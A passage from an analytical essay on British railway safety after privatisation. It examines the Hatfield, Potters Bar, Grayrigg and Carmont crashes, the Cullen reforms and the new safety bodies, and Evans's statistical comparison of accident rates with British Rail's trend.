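Old rail can stay in the track safely for a while if trains go slowly enough. The official investigators concluded that Railtrack and its contractor should have replaced this rail or imposed a temporary speed restriction. Their interim findings appear in the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002). Gray, citing the final report, describes a company biased towards punctuality and markedly reluctant to impose speed limits. One would expect this of a company charged for every minute of delay. This is evidence of a general bias, but it does not show that anyone kept trains at full speed on this curve to save money.

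Balfour Beatty's track inspections were very poor. Tony Bingham, a barrister writing in the trade magazine Building, summarised what the criminal court heard about the company's depot at Hitchin. Trackmen were supposed to check every yard by eye each week, and one admitted that his checks were useless. A section manager was supposed to carry out a special inspection every eight weeks, but let the gap grow to five and a half months and forged a record of one inspection. Ultrasonic tests gave results that indicated danger, but the people who received them had not been trained to recognise it. The court concluded that the visual inspections were largely a useless formality, and that senior management ought to have known.

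On that curve the inspectors could see an approaching express for only four seconds, so they often inspected the rail from the path beside the track. Railtrack controlled access to its line, so the contractor could not simply have given them more time. The Health and Safety Executive noted in an interim report, quoted by BreakingNews.ie, that the ultrasonic techniques did not appear to have been developed specifically for these cracks.

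Better inspections would have shown Railtrack how bad the rail had become. But Railtrack already knew enough to order a replacement and call the job urgent, so the companies had shared enough information about the hazard to prompt action. The severity of the cracking was not conveyed, and nobody intervened when the rail was not replaced on time. *Remembering Hatfield*, from the industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), blames the industry "collectively" for failing to act on the warnings.

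### Who could check the contractors?

Railtrack's zones relied on their own managers to audit Balfour Beatty. Kemp quotes investigators' interviews with two managers from one zone. The compliance and engineering manager found discussions of track work at Hitchin too technical to follow. The quality standards manager said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although his job description required excellent knowledge of both. Kemp argues that Railtrack had handed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors.

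That explanation must be incomplete, because Hind, Ventry and Hardy plainly knew a good deal about cracked rails. Railtrack had kept some expertise at the centre but lacked it where staff had to judge contractors' work. An auditor who doesn't understand the engineering can still check that an inspection form exists, but at Hitchin the forms themselves were part of the problem.

The investigators' 2002 recommendations also point to problems in how Railtrack worked with its contractors. They wanted Railtrack to start installing systems that would provide basic information, such as the number of track defects, and preserve records when one contractor replaced another. They also wanted changes to safety standards to reach contractors without lengthy contract amendments, and asked for someone to specify who was responsible for imposing speed restrictions on badly worn track. A single organisation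 could also have poor records and unclear responsibilities, but it would not need to amend a contract before telling its own track workers about a new rule.

Evidence in Lord Cullen's second report, of 2001, suggests that the problems at Balfour Beatty's depot were not isolated. Only about 60% of contractors' work complied with the requirements of the safety cases, and contractors were checking other contractors. There were some 2,000 firms, with about 100,000 workers. As many as seven firms could sponsor one worker's safety card, so each could easily suppose that another had looked after his training or kept track of his hours.

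The 60% figure is striking but hard to interpret. Breaches of a safety case can range from a missing signature to a missing bolt, and without a comparable figure for British Rail's own gangs, it doesn't show that standards had fallen. The large number of firms is more useful evidence, because it shows how much supervision the arrangement needed from a company whose supervisors sometimes didn't understand the work.

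Railtrack then discovered how little it knew about its own network. A week after the crash it suspected cracking at some 1,800 sites. By the following May it had identified 6,821 and imposed 1,286 temporary speed restrictions, compared with the usual 150 to 200 in a four-week period. Some of the rise came from closer inspection, but six weeks after the crash Winsor wrote that Railtrack still did not appear to understand the scale of the problem. About 500 miles of rail needed replacing. Timetables did not return to something like normal until May 2001, so passengers and train operators faced seven months of delays because Railtrack had lacked this information for years.

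### Maintenance or governance?

The official explanation of Hatfield is that the rail broke because it was full of fatigue cracks, that Balfour Beatty failed to manage inspection and maintenance effectively, and that Railtrack failed to manage Balfour Beatty.

The full report containing this explanation did not appear until July 2006, almost six years after the crash, because the investigators had to wait for the criminal trials. Prosecutors charged both companies and five managers in 2003. In 2005 the judge threw out the manslaughter charges against the managers and Balfour Beatty, according to another article in Building. Balfour Beatty then admitted a health and safety offence, and the jury convicted Network Rail, as Railtrack's successor, of another. The court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million. The Court of Appeal cut the larger fine to £7.5 million because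 it thought the gap between the two was too wide (Taylor 2006, *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m*).

The wait harmed learning less than it had at Southall. The Health and Safety Executive published its first interim report within three days, and the investigators shared their technical findings with the industry's own inquiry. Prosecution still restricted what people would say. According to the World Socialist Web Site, John Mitchell, who chaired the industry inquiry, complained that company lawyers had advised staff not to make incriminating statements.

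Kemp criticises the official report for containing, in about 250 pages, almost nothing about how normal traffic had come to crack the rails. He distinguishes design controls, which prevent a hazard, from operational controls, which catch it once it arises. Nobody had designed trains and track together to limit this kind of fatigue, so safety depended entirely on inspection and maintenance. Railtrack's maintenance managers were short of money and lacked the political influence to make the rest of the industry change its trains. Kemp largely blames a structure in which no single body was accountable for the safety of the whole railway.

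Kemp declares an interest, as he was engineering director of the company that designed the locomotive in the crash. Blaming governance reflects better on designers than blaming stiff suspensions. But the Ingenia engineers, from Network Rail and outside firms, agree with him that the industry has to manage both sides of the interface. In their 2002 recommendations, the official investigators also asked Railtrack and the train operators to review track and train design together, although the investigators listed this among the contributory factors.

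The harder problem for Kemp is that the trains that ran through Hatfield were designed before the break-up. British Rail ordered them under the specifications that left out this cracking. Kemp describes how speed, weight and power rose gradually over thirty years, while no single change seemed to justify starting the safety analysis again. The break-up cannot have caused that drift, but it did make the problem harder to correct by giving the wheel and the rail to separate companies with separate budgets. Kemp's argument explains why rails were cracking all over the network, while the official account explains why the rail at Hatfield was still carrying trains at 115 mph.

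Gerald Corbett, who ran Railtrack at the time, now sides with Kemp's view of the structure. In Railnews' *Former Railtrack chief predicts eventual reprivatisation* (2026), an interview about his memoir, he said that the railway's fragmentation caused the rail to fail. He contrasted this with Ladbroke Grove, where he cited doubts about Thames Trains' driver training. His account is convenient for the man who led the company responsible for the rail, and it fits poorly with Cullen's findings about Railtrack's handling of signal SN109. To his credit, Corbett also said that Hatfield "manifestly was Railtrack's accountability". He offered to resign at once and received a great deal of support, but left a month later at the board's request. The chairman told him that people might stop attacking the company if he went.

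His recollection complicates the claim that fragmentation left nobody responsible. Everyone, including the company's chief executive, knew which company was answerable for the rail, but the rail was still not replaced. The gap Kemp describes was in responsibility for the relationship between the rail and the wheels.

### Potters Bar

The crash at Potters Bar, a few miles south of Hatfield, is a simpler test of what happened when Railtrack hired other firms to look after its track, because it involved no such interface between companies' equipment. On 10 May 2002, a train from King's Cross to King's Lynn was travelling at 97 mph when it crossed a set of points, the movable rails that steer trains from one track to another. The points shifted under the train, according to *20 years remembering potters bar crash*, published by the rail regulator, ORR. The fourth carriage broke away, flipped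 into the air and wedged itself under the station canopy. Seven people died and 76 were injured.

Jarvis, another contractor, maintained the points. The nuts securing the stretcher bars, steel rods that hold the two movable rails the right distance apart, had come loose. Jarvis suggested that someone had sabotaged the points. *Potters Bar Derailment Investigation*, by Hawkins, the consultancy that Jarvis hired, gives the company's case that its internal investigation showed staff had done all the scheduled maintenance, and that the points had no significant history of trouble.

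The Health and Safety Executive rejected the sabotage theory in May 2003. It found no evidence of deliberate interference and blamed the poor condition of the points. The Independent reported that the executive also found the railway had responded inadequately to a report of a rough ride in the area on the night before the crash. The railway therefore had a warning about the right place and hours in which to act on it.

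Investigators found it harder to explain how the points got into that state. Public Finance's *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (2005) reports that, after three years, a Rail Safety and Standards Board inquiry found "no conclusive evidence of any one cause", though it thought flawed maintenance likely. Its panel called sabotage highly unlikely but did not rule it out. *Potters Bar derailment inquest report* (2021), from the passenger watchdog London TravelWatch, attributes the loose nuts to vibration from passing trains over time. It took extensive research and testing to explain how this happened and why routine inspections had missed it.

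The case against contracting out is therefore weaker here than newspapers suggested at the time. If Jarvis did carry out its schedule, the schedule was inadequate, and a contractor has little reason to question a schedule it is following. The contract may also have contributed to the sabotage theory, since a firm facing blame and the loss of work has reason to favour an outside explanation. Both points are only inferences, because the investigations did not compare Jarvis with an in-house team.

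A later accident provides a rough comparison, because Network Rail had by then taken track maintenance back in-house. In February 2007, nearly five years after Potters Bar, a train derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg in Cumbria. Staff had missed an inspection, and stretcher bars were again involved. SHP's *design flaw and inspection failure caused grayrigg derailment* reports RAIB's conclusion that Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding of the design, maintenance and inspection" of these parts. Employing the maintenance staff directly had not been enough to give Network Rail that understanding.

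## The Cullen findings and the new safety bodies, 2001 to 2026

Lord Cullen published the second part of his Ladbroke Grove inquiry on 20 September 2001, nearly eight months before Potters Bar. The first part had dealt with the Ladbroke Grove crash. The second covered how the whole industry managed safety and explained why the divided railway learned so slowly. Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded* reported that ministers immediately accepted all 74 recommendations.

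Uff had declined to judge privatisation, but Cullen concluded that fragmentation had "hampered the learning of lessons" from accidents (quoted in the Irish Times' *New rail bodies needed to put safety back on track*).

### What Cullen found about the split

Cullen found that companies had become defensive when they investigated accidents, and that their investigations tended to stop at the local fault, such as a driver who missed a signal. He also found that a high proportion of accidents and near misses followed unsafe actions rooted in poor safety management, according to Thompsons' *cullen 2 railtrack 0*, a summary by a law firm that acts for trade unions. An investigation that stops at the driver's mistake therefore misses any underlying management problem, which is likely to recur elsewhere.

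The industry's structure gave companies reasons to stop investigations early. The findings could affect who paid for a delay, who kept a contract and whom prosecutors charged. Customers and rivals could also read any frank account a firm gave of its own weaknesses. Still, British Rail had none of these incentives and did much the same after the Queenstown Road signalling fault, when it started disciplinary proceedings against one tester.

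Cullen also found that nobody tracked recommendations. An inquiry into an incident might address its recommendations to several companies, but once it had reported, no one was responsible for asking each company what it had done. The clearest example is Railtrack's neglect of the recommendations made after Royal Oak and the 1998 near miss. However, this example doesn't fit the case against fragmentation well, because Railtrack could have tracked those recommendations itself.

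Training had become narrower, and the industry had lost what Cullen called its corporate memory. British Rail's managers had often done several of the jobs they supervised, but after the split, separate firms trained drivers, signallers and track workers, each for its own purposes. Experienced people left, taking with them knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a particular signal stood where it did. This loss is hard to measure, and people who worked under both arrangements may remember the earlier one too kindly.

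After the sale of British Rail's research arm, railway companies had to buy studies from its new owner or another supplier. Most of the first franchises lasted about seven years. A train operator had little reason to pay for research on cracked rails that might take ten years and would help its competitors as much as itself. Economists call this a free-rider problem, which arises when many firms would benefit from knowledge that any one of them would have to pay for. A single railway doesn't have this problem, although it can still neglect research or ignore the results.

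Cullen thought leadership was the first requirement for a good safety culture. According to Thompsons, he found that fragmentation had made it difficult for anyone to lead or for the industry to act together. Railtrack was the obvious candidate to lead, but it was also the train operators' landlord and often their opponent in disputes over delays. The regulators could punish or forbid, but this did not amount to leading the industry.

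Cullen recommended that senior executives schedule at least an hour a week to talk to front-line staff about safety, that middle managers spend an hour a day doing so, and that first-line managers spend 30% of their time out on the railway. These recommendations did not depend on how ownership of the railway was divided, and British Rail could have used them in 1985, before privatisation.

### The companies that disagreed

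Some companies, however, told Cullen that they saw no deficiency, and Railtrack's safety director argued that the split had made accountability clearer.

He had a point, because in a large organisation it can be unclear for years which department is responsible for a hazard. A contract or a safety case has to state who does what. No one at British Rail had effective control of the Waterloo signalling scheme before the Clapham crash, but it was clear which company was responsible for the rail at Hatfield.

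But, as at Hatfield, clear responsibility for each part did not make anyone responsible for how the parts worked together. The witnesses also had interests to protect. Railtrack's safety director was defending the company that set the industry's standards, the train operators were defending their own record, and the unions on the other side had opposed privatisation from the start.

British Rail compares less well with the privatised railway than some critics implied, because both made major changes to signals only after fatal collisions. Thompsons mentions the changes that followed the collisions at Purley and Watford. The Purley crash killed five people in 1989, under British Rail, at a signal that drivers had passed at red four times in the previous five years. The Watford crash killed one person in 1996, under Railtrack.

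Cullen left the separate companies in place. He proposed new bodies to do jobs that none of the companies was doing, and over the next few years the industry and the government created most of them.

### A shared body for standards, data and research

At the end of 2000 Railtrack moved the directorate that wrote Railway Group Standards into a separate subsidiary. Cullen wanted a body independent of any one company, and the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) took over the standards work in April 2003. It is a not-for-profit company whose members are the firms in the industry.

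A firm that wants to change a standard puts its proposal to an RSSB committee, which has seats for the track owner, passenger and freight operators, train owners and suppliers. RSSB's staff work out the costs and the effect on risk, consult the industry and publish the new version. Operating licences oblige companies to follow the standards. The procedure is slow, but it requires people who know about wheels and people who know about rails to consider the same proposal. It doesn't resolve Kemp's objection that some problems involve too many trade-offs for any standard to settle.

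RSSB also runs a national database in which companies record accidents, near misses and equipment failures. Its analysts use these records to estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare to estimate from past accidents alone. They count the events that can lead to these accidents, such as SPADs, and multiply by the chance that one of those events ends in a collision. Murphy used the same reasoning for a single signal, SN109.

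After Ladbroke Grove, the industry also changed how it graded SPADs. Staff now score each one from 0 to 28 for how bad it could have been, based on how near the train came to a point where it could have hit another and how fast it might have been going. A score of 20 or more counts as potentially severe, even if nobody noticed anything on the day. Under this system, the eight SPADs at SN109 in which the trains stopped in time should have produced a run of high scores, which would have been much harder to ignore.

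The scoring works only if people record the right things. Before Clapham, Clifford Hale drew the wrong conclusion from a computer system because it put dead bulbs and dangerous signals in the same category.

Members pay for RSSB through a levy, and the government has contributed money for research. The levy deals with the free-rider problem, since every firm pays and can use the results. RSSB's weakness is that it depends on its members' agreement. It can show them that a problem crosses company boundaries, but it can't order the companies involved to fix it.

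### Investigation without blame

The Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003 established the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which started work in October 2005. RAIB investigates the causes of accidents to prevent others. It doesn't determine blame or liability, or prosecute anyone.

Inspectors from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch can enter railway property, take evidence and require people to answer questions. They don't pass witness statements to the police or the companies unless a court orders it, so a track worker can admit to skipping a check without the admission going straight to prosecutors. This partly addresses the defensiveness that Cullen described. But the police and the safety regulator still run their own investigations, and a worker who knows this may be careful about what he says.

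RAIB sends its recommendations to the regulator, ORR, which must make sure that the companies consider them and must report back to RAIB, normally within a year, on what the companies have done. One body therefore now keeps track of the recommendations. A company can still reject a recommendation after considering it, but it has to give its reason to ORR, which will follow up.

Follow-up of old recommendations also became more thorough. According to ORR, Cullen's two reports and his joint inquiry with Uff on train protection made 200 recommendations, 28 of them on train protection, and the industry had closed or addressed all of them by the twentieth anniversary of the Ladbroke Grove crash. Those labels describe paperwork as much as risk. ORR seems to have understood this, because it then commissioned a survivor to give an informed passenger's view of what the industry had learned, which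 it published as the *Pam Warren Report*.

### Reporting in confidence

Some hazards go unreported because the people who know about them fear the consequences. A driver may not want to tell his manager that the roster leaves him exhausted, and a contractor's employee may stay silent for fear of losing the next job. CIRAS, the railway's confidential reporting system, began in Scotland in 1996 as a project between ScotRail and the University of Strathclyde. The government extended it to the whole network after Ladbroke Grove.

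A worker contacts CIRAS by phone or in writing. Its staff interview the worker, remove any identifying details, and send the concern to the company that can act on it. CIRAS passes the company's reply to the worker and publishes some of the exchanges so that others can learn from them.

Confidential reporting has an extra use on a divided railway, because a worker at one firm can raise a concern about another without going through two sets of managers and a contract. But removing the details that identify the worker can also remove those an engineer would need to find the fault, and a company that doesn't believe the report has nobody to question.

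### Authority over projects that span companies

A train protection system needs equipment on both the track and the trains, and it is useless unless the two work together. Cullen's idea was a system authority with the power to direct such a project across all the companies involved. The Great Western pilot of automatic train protection had no such authority.

Despite its name, the Wheel Rail Interface Systems Authority, set up after Hatfield, was mainly a way for engineers from different companies to pool what they knew. Its work later passed to one of several committees that RSSB supports, each covering an interface such as the one between vehicles and track. The committee's research was good. Engineers built a computer model that predicts how much a given train will damage a given curve from the energy lost as its wheels drag across the rail. One odd result is that moderate dragging does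 the most harm, because severe dragging wears the surface away before cracks can grow.

This also helped improve financial incentives. Track access charges came to reflect this kind of damage, so a train with a gentler suspension costs less to run. That gives the train's owner a reason to limit damage to the rail, a reason nobody at a train company had in 2000.

The lack of a leader got the weakest response of all Cullen's findings. These committees can advise and persuade but cannot direct, so they fell short of what a "system authority" was supposed to be. The Strategic Rail Authority, which the government created in 2001 to plan for the whole industry, had more power, but ministers had abolished it by the end of 2006.

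### Who judges a safety case

The government removed the most obvious conflict of interest before Cullen's second report came out. From the end of 2000, new regulations made the Health and Safety Executive, instead of Railtrack, responsible for judging train operators' safety cases, so one public body judged both Railtrack and its customers by the same standard.

The change had a drawback, since Railtrack had known more about its own track than any inspector did. The Executive, like the Railway Inspectorate at Paddington, still had to rely heavily on documents that companies wrote about themselves.

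In 2006 ORR took over safety regulation from the Executive, and new regulations replaced safety cases with certificates for train operators and authorisations for track owners. The regulations also required railway companies to cooperate with each other on safety. This is the closest the law came to making someone responsible for the interfaces between companies, although each company can easily leave a shared duty to the others.

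### Taking maintenance in-house, and Grayrigg

Network Rail, a not-for-profit company, replaced Railtrack in October 2002. A year later it announced that it would take all routine track maintenance away from contractors, and by the end of 2004 more than 15,000 workers had transferred to Network Rail. Contractors still did renewals, such as laying new track, and construction. The aim was to know the condition of the track directly instead of through contractors' records. If the division between Railtrack and its contractors had caused the ignorance at Hatfield, bringing maintenance in-house should have ended it.

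On the evening of 23 February 2007, all nine carriages of a Virgin Trains express from London to Glasgow derailed at 95 mph on a set of points near Grayrigg in Cumbria, and eight went down an embankment. One passenger died, and 30 other people were seriously injured. RAIB's *Derailment at Grayrigg, 23 February 2007* (2008) describes the sequence of events in detail.

The bolts joining one of the points' stretcher bars to the right-hand movable rail worked loose and came out. This alone might not have caused a crash, but staff had also set the gap between the movable rail and the fixed rail beside it to about 8 mm, where the maintenance documents specified 1.5 mm. When the bar detached, the left-hand movable rail sprang far enough across for the backs of passing wheels to strike it. The blows broke or loosened the other bars one after another, until nothing held the rail in place.

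A weekly inspection on 18 February should have found the damage. A supervisor had planned to inspect a shorter stretch of track, but on the Monday before, he agreed to continue north to include these points. He forgot during the week. RAIB concluded that the crash would not have happened without all three of the failed joint, the wide gap and the missed inspection.

Network Rail had other chances to find out. On 7 January its staff found the bolts of the same joint undone and fitted new ones. On 12 February a train that measures clearances along the line scanned the points, and its measurements indicated that wheels were already striking the movable rail. On 21 February, two days before the crash, another measuring train took pictures in which the joints of a second bar were missing. Network Rail's own trains had collected this information, and no contract separated it from the people who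 could have closed the line, but nobody acted on it.

Network Rail also had no systematic overview of how individual components of its points performed. It didn't record when staff tightened a bolt, so nobody could tell how often a joint had worked loose. RAIB calculated that the joint's design couldn't guarantee enough clamping force to withstand normal traffic, so safety depended heavily on inspection. Network Rail had about 13,500 switches of this design and believed that the risk was low and under control.

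The design had been in use for more than 35 years, and the type of stretcher bar for more than 50. British Rail, Railtrack and Network Rail had all relied on it. Nobody seems to have had the missing knowledge, which counts against the view that fragmentation destroyed the railway's knowledge. Taking maintenance in-house could not restore this understanding, because British Rail had probably never had it.

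Loose fastenings on stretcher bars had also played a part at Potters Bar, less than five years earlier, though the bars there were of a different, adjustable type. Learning about one type of bar doesn't automatically teach people how to keep any bolted joint tight under a passing train. Davies had tried to overcome the same narrowness when he told British Rail's depots that the faults at Oxted concerned all of them.

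RAIB itself did well. It published its immediate findings three days after the crash, issued urgent safety advice on points in June and November 2007, and completed its full report in October 2008, after 20 months. The full official report on Hatfield had taken almost six years. In June 2008 ORR used RAIB's findings to serve a legal notice on Network Rail about the design of the joint, and the company appealed. Because the investigation was separate from the prosecution, as intended, the industry had the technical explanation more than three years before the court fined Network Rail £4 million in 2012.

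### Carmont

The accident at Carmont, in Aberdeenshire, involved work that Network Rail still bought from other firms. On the morning of 12 August 2020, after very heavy rain, a ScotRail train set out from Aberdeen for Glasgow. A landslip blocked the line ahead, so the signaller arranged for the train to go back. The driver asked whether he should go slower than usual, and the signaller told him that normal speed was fine. The train was travelling at 73 mph when it derailed on stones and gravel that water had washed onto the track. Three of the nine people on board died: the driver, the conductor and a passenger.

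The gravel came from a drain on the slope above the line. The engineering firm Arup had designed it, and Carillion, a construction company, built it for Network Rail in 2011 and 2012. RAIB found in its March 2022 report that Carillion had not built it to the design. In particular, it had added a low bank of earth across the slope. In the storm, this bank collected water that would otherwise have spread across the hillside, and sent it into the steepest part of the drain's trench, where it washed out the gravel.

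Here the boundary between firms clearly mattered. Arup, the designer, didn't know what Carillion had built, and Network Rail's project team didn't notice that it differed from the design, so neither Arup nor anyone at Network Rail assessed the bank of earth. The process for handing over safety information from the project to the people who would maintain the drain also failed. Network Rail did not enter the upper part of the drain in its maintenance system, and RAIB found no sign that anyone had inspected that part between its completion and the crash. After Carillion went into liquidation in January 2018, it could no longer explain why it had built the bank or warn anyone about it.

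Most of this resembles what Hidden found at Clapham, though. An independent comparison of the finished drain with the drawings would have found the bank, just as an independent wire count would have found the loose wire there. As the client, Network Rail could have insisted on that comparison.

Network Rail had also failed to slow the train. Its control room had no procedure for slowing trains after rain this intense on a slope that wasn't on its list of places at risk. The company paid for a weather service that could show how hard it was raining and where, but had not trained its controllers to use it properly. RAIB found that Network Rail had known that extreme rain was a threat but had not recognised how little its precautions did to protect against sudden summer storms.

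RAIB made 20 recommendations. In 2023 Network Rail pleaded guilty to health and safety offences, and the court fined it £6.7 million.

Neither accident isolates the effect of splitting up the railway. Network Rail was the sole owner at Grayrigg but had inherited the points, and at Carmont both it and a contractor made mistakes. In both cases, the knowledge that would have prevented the crash concerned Network Rail's own property. The boundary with Carillion made it harder for Network Rail to learn about the drain at Carmont, but Network Rail also failed to learn about the points at Grayrigg, where there was no such boundary.

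### Reuniting track and trains

The government now plans to end the separation of track and trains by creating a public body, Great British Railways, that will absorb Network Rail and run most passenger services. Under a 2024 law, passenger operators move into public ownership as their contracts end, and many have already done so.

The bill to create Great British Railways was still going through Parliament in late 2026. On 9 November the government announced a further change to it that would protect railcard-style discounts in law (Department for Transport, *Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment*, 2026).

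Ministers want the new body to plan trains and infrastructure together, according to the Department for Transport's *Great British Railways rolling stock and infrastructure strategy* (2026). This may be the most useful part of the reform for safety. One organisation could weigh the cost of a softer suspension against the cost of a cracked rail, which was no one's job before Hatfield.

Even so, the reunion will be incomplete. Private companies still own most of the trains. The Association of British Commuters' *The Railways Bill must secure public ownership of rolling stock* (2026) criticises the government for promising only to "consider" buying new ones, and expects replacing the leasing system to take decades. The association campaigns for public ownership, but its estimate is plausible because trains last thirty years or more. Freight companies and a few independent passenger operators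 will also remain separate. They will depend on Great British Railways for access to the track while it runs trains of its own. This arrangement will need watching for the same reason that Railtrack's power over its customers' safety cases did.

### The regulator's view of the interfaces

The *Chief Inspector's review* for 2025 to 2026, by Richard Hines, chief inspector of railways at ORR, covers the railway just before this change. Hines describes safety performance as broadly stable, but says that some of the most significant risks arise at the interfaces between operators, track owners and their suppliers. These risks, he writes, "require active leadership, not coordination alone." Cullen had made much the same complaint 25 years earlier. By the time of Hines's review, the industry had RSSB, its committees and a legal duty to cooperate, all of which are forms of coordination.

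His example is overspeeding, which he calls one of the most significant and insufficiently controlled risks on the railway. Its causes are well understood, and in his view the industry's difficulty is "not one of knowledge, but of execution and system leadership." If he is right, the new bodies have largely restored the railway's ability to find out what is wrong. But they haven't supplied anyone who can make all the companies act. Reducing overspeeding may involve signals, cab equipment and driver training, which until recently belonged to different organisations.

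Hines praises the separate companies' joint programme on the condition of freight wagons for improving the control of risk. He also finds weaknesses that have little to do with company boundaries. Network Rail's own regions differ in how well they manage their assets and plan work, and firms' evidence of their own safety too often shows only that arrangements exist on paper, not that staff follow them.

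Hines sees Great British Railways as a significant opportunity to strengthen leadership and simplify accountability, if the government and the industry carry out the reform effectively. His review doesn't estimate how much of the railway's risk lies at the interfaces, so it can't be used to judge how much safer a merger would make the network. He also worries about the risks of the change itself. Companies must show that their precautions still work while responsibilities move between organisations, and he promises a firm approach where it becomes unclear who owns a risk. His concern is reasonable, because British Rail's signalling department went through four reorganisations in the six years before Clapham.

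## What the accident figures show

The crashes at Southall, Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Potters Bar happened within five years. The inquiries traced where warnings stopped being passed on, but they could not establish whether the railway as a whole had become more dangerous, because each examined one crash and not the crashes that were avoided. Andrew Evans, who wrote the OECD survey, tried to answer that question with statistics.

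### Extending British Rail's trend

British Rail had been getting safer for decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison would favour the privatised railway. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) instead fitted a curve to British Rail's accident record from 1967 to 1993, extended it to 2003, and checked whether the privatised railway did better or worse than the curve.

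The method assumes that accidents happen at random, at an average rate that changes by a constant percentage each year. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, gives the expected number of accidents in year t as a × k × e^(bt), where k is the distance trains ran that year, a sets the general level and b is the yearly rate of change. For fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns, b was −5.0% a year under British Rail.

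Nobody can know whether that fall would have continued. British Rail might have run out of easy improvements, in which case the curve makes its successors look worse than they should, or a new device might have made the railway safer still. Elvik, who reviewed studies of this type for a Norwegian research programme in 2006, thought that continuing the past trend was perhaps the most reasonable assumption, provided the trend described the past well.

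### Nine fatal accidents against 10.8

British Rail had 71 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns in those 27 years, which killed 261 people, or about 3.7 per accident. Evans's curve gives 10.8 such accidents for 1994 to 2003, but there were nine. At British Rail's average number of deaths per accident, the expected death toll was 39.6, but 59 people died.

There were slightly fewer crashes than expected from the trend, but many more deaths. Ladbroke Grove accounts for the difference, with 31 of the 59 deaths. British Rail had two crashes on that scale among its 71, at Hither Green in 1967 and Clapham in 1988. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident with more than 30 deaths in a run of nine fatal accidents is a little over one in five. Evans saw no specific link between privatisation and the severity of Ladbroke Grove, because British Rail would have been running the same types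 of train.

The table sets out all his comparisons, as the OECD survey gives them.

| Class of accident after the break-up | Actual | Expected on British Rail's trend | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 9 | 10.8 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| Deaths in those accidents | 59 | 39.6 | +19.4 | 28.9 |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train (trespassers excluded) | 209 | 319 | −110 | 26 |
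| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 28 | 43.5 | −15.5 | 11.4 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 915 | 1,146 | −231 | 55 |

The standard error measures how far a figure could easily be out by chance. As a rule of thumb, a difference smaller than about twice its standard error could be luck. For fatal train accidents, the difference of −1.8 is well inside that margin. Two standard errors either side of it run from about twelve fewer accidents than expected to about eight more. (Twelve fewer than 10.8 is impossible, so the range is only approximate.)

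This test can detect only large changes. The privatised railway would have needed about 21 fatal train accidents in ten years, almost double the expected number, before the excess counted as statistically significant. If the break-up had caused three extra fatal crashes in the decade, a rise of more than a quarter, Evans would very probably have missed it, and he would have been just as likely to miss an improvement of the same size. He is correct that there is no evidence that privatisation made safety worse, but this does not show that it had no such effect.

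The last class in the table is more informative because its numbers are larger. Significant train accidents fell about 20% below the trend, a difference more than four times its standard error. This makes a large general deterioration hard to believe. But this class covers every railway in Great Britain, including metros such as the London Underground that were not part of the break-up. Accidents to individuals also fell far below the trend, though many of these involve a track worker or a passenger at a platform and have less to do with the problems the inquiries investigated. Evans did not credit privatisation with either improvement, because other changes could have caused them.

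The timing of the accidents also weakens the case against the break-up. Evans grouped the fatal train accidents into five-year periods, because there are too few in any single year. The rate was roughly on British Rail's trend from 1994 to 1998 and below it from 1999 to 2003, the period that includes Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Potters Bar.

### Wolmar's objection

The railway journalist Christian Wolmar argued in 2001 that the accident figures were irrelevant. He examined in detail the decisions that led to the Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield crashes and concluded that neither would have happened under British Rail.

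Evans replies in the OECD survey that such arguments are plausible but that nobody can prove them. Even if Wolmar were right about both crashes, it would not settle the matter, because British Rail might have had other accidents had it continued. People can study the accidents that a change causes but not those it prevents, so judging by particular crashes will nearly always make a change look bad.

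This seems right about the railway's overall safety, but it is less useful for judging the effects of the division. Suppose that separating track from trains caused two crashes, while newer equipment and more inspectors prevented three. Evans's total would show an improvement, but the damage Wolmar found would still be real. Someone deciding whether to divide another industry would want to know about the two crashes, because the equipment and the inspectors could have come without the division.

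Wolmar's argument also needs a counterfactual, and his is weak. British Rail designed the Paddington layout, and its rails had broken from the same kind of fatigue. If British Rail had continued, it might have replaced the rail at Welham Green sooner, but it might also have taken eighteen months over the instruction.

### Other studies and other countries

Evans's survey also describes a review by Elvik, who found 25 studies of the effects of deregulation on transport safety and concluded that it did not appear to have made transport less safe. Only two of the studies concerned railways, and one of those was Evans's own. Elvik added that the improvement in railway safety was statistically associated with deregulation but not necessarily caused by it.

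Egan and colleagues (2007) looked for studies of privatisation in any industry in OECD countries from 1945 onwards. Of 13,532 possibly relevant studies, only 11 met their standards. They found no robust evidence linking privatisation to more injuries among employees or customers, although the strongest study found more stress-related illness after a privatisation that cut jobs. They wrote that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void". The only railway study they included was, again, an early version of Evans's.

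Evans, Elvik and Egan therefore count as one finding about British trains, not three, because Elvik and Egan are reviews that accepted Evans's result.

The American evidence is independent of Evans, but it concerns railways that were already private. The reforms of the 1970s and 1980 mainly freed them to set prices and choose their traffic. Savage (2003) studied the years from 1960 to 2002. In the 1960s, railways short of money had neglected their track while running heavier freight wagons, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. After the reforms, deaths fell among staff, trespassers and people using level crossings. Savage put this down partly to healthier finances, partly to a federal regulator with stronger powers that made sure the companies invested, and partly to federal money for crossings. Clarke and Loeb (2005), using data for 1976 to 1992, also found fewer deaths after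 deregulation and suspected that higher profits were the reason. Both studies suggest that a railway's budget affects its safety, which supports Kemp's point that British privatisation never paid for the maintenance the track needed. They offer little evidence about the effects of dividing a railway among many firms.

Japan privatised its national railway in 1987 but did not separate track from trains. Evans applied his method to train accidents there from 1971 to 2006, including non-fatal ones. The accident rate had been falling by 5.0% a year before privatisation. Afterwards it was slightly lower than that trend predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result held when he excluded the Shinkansen, the very safe high-speed lines, whose growth from 5% to 18% of traffic might have explained it.

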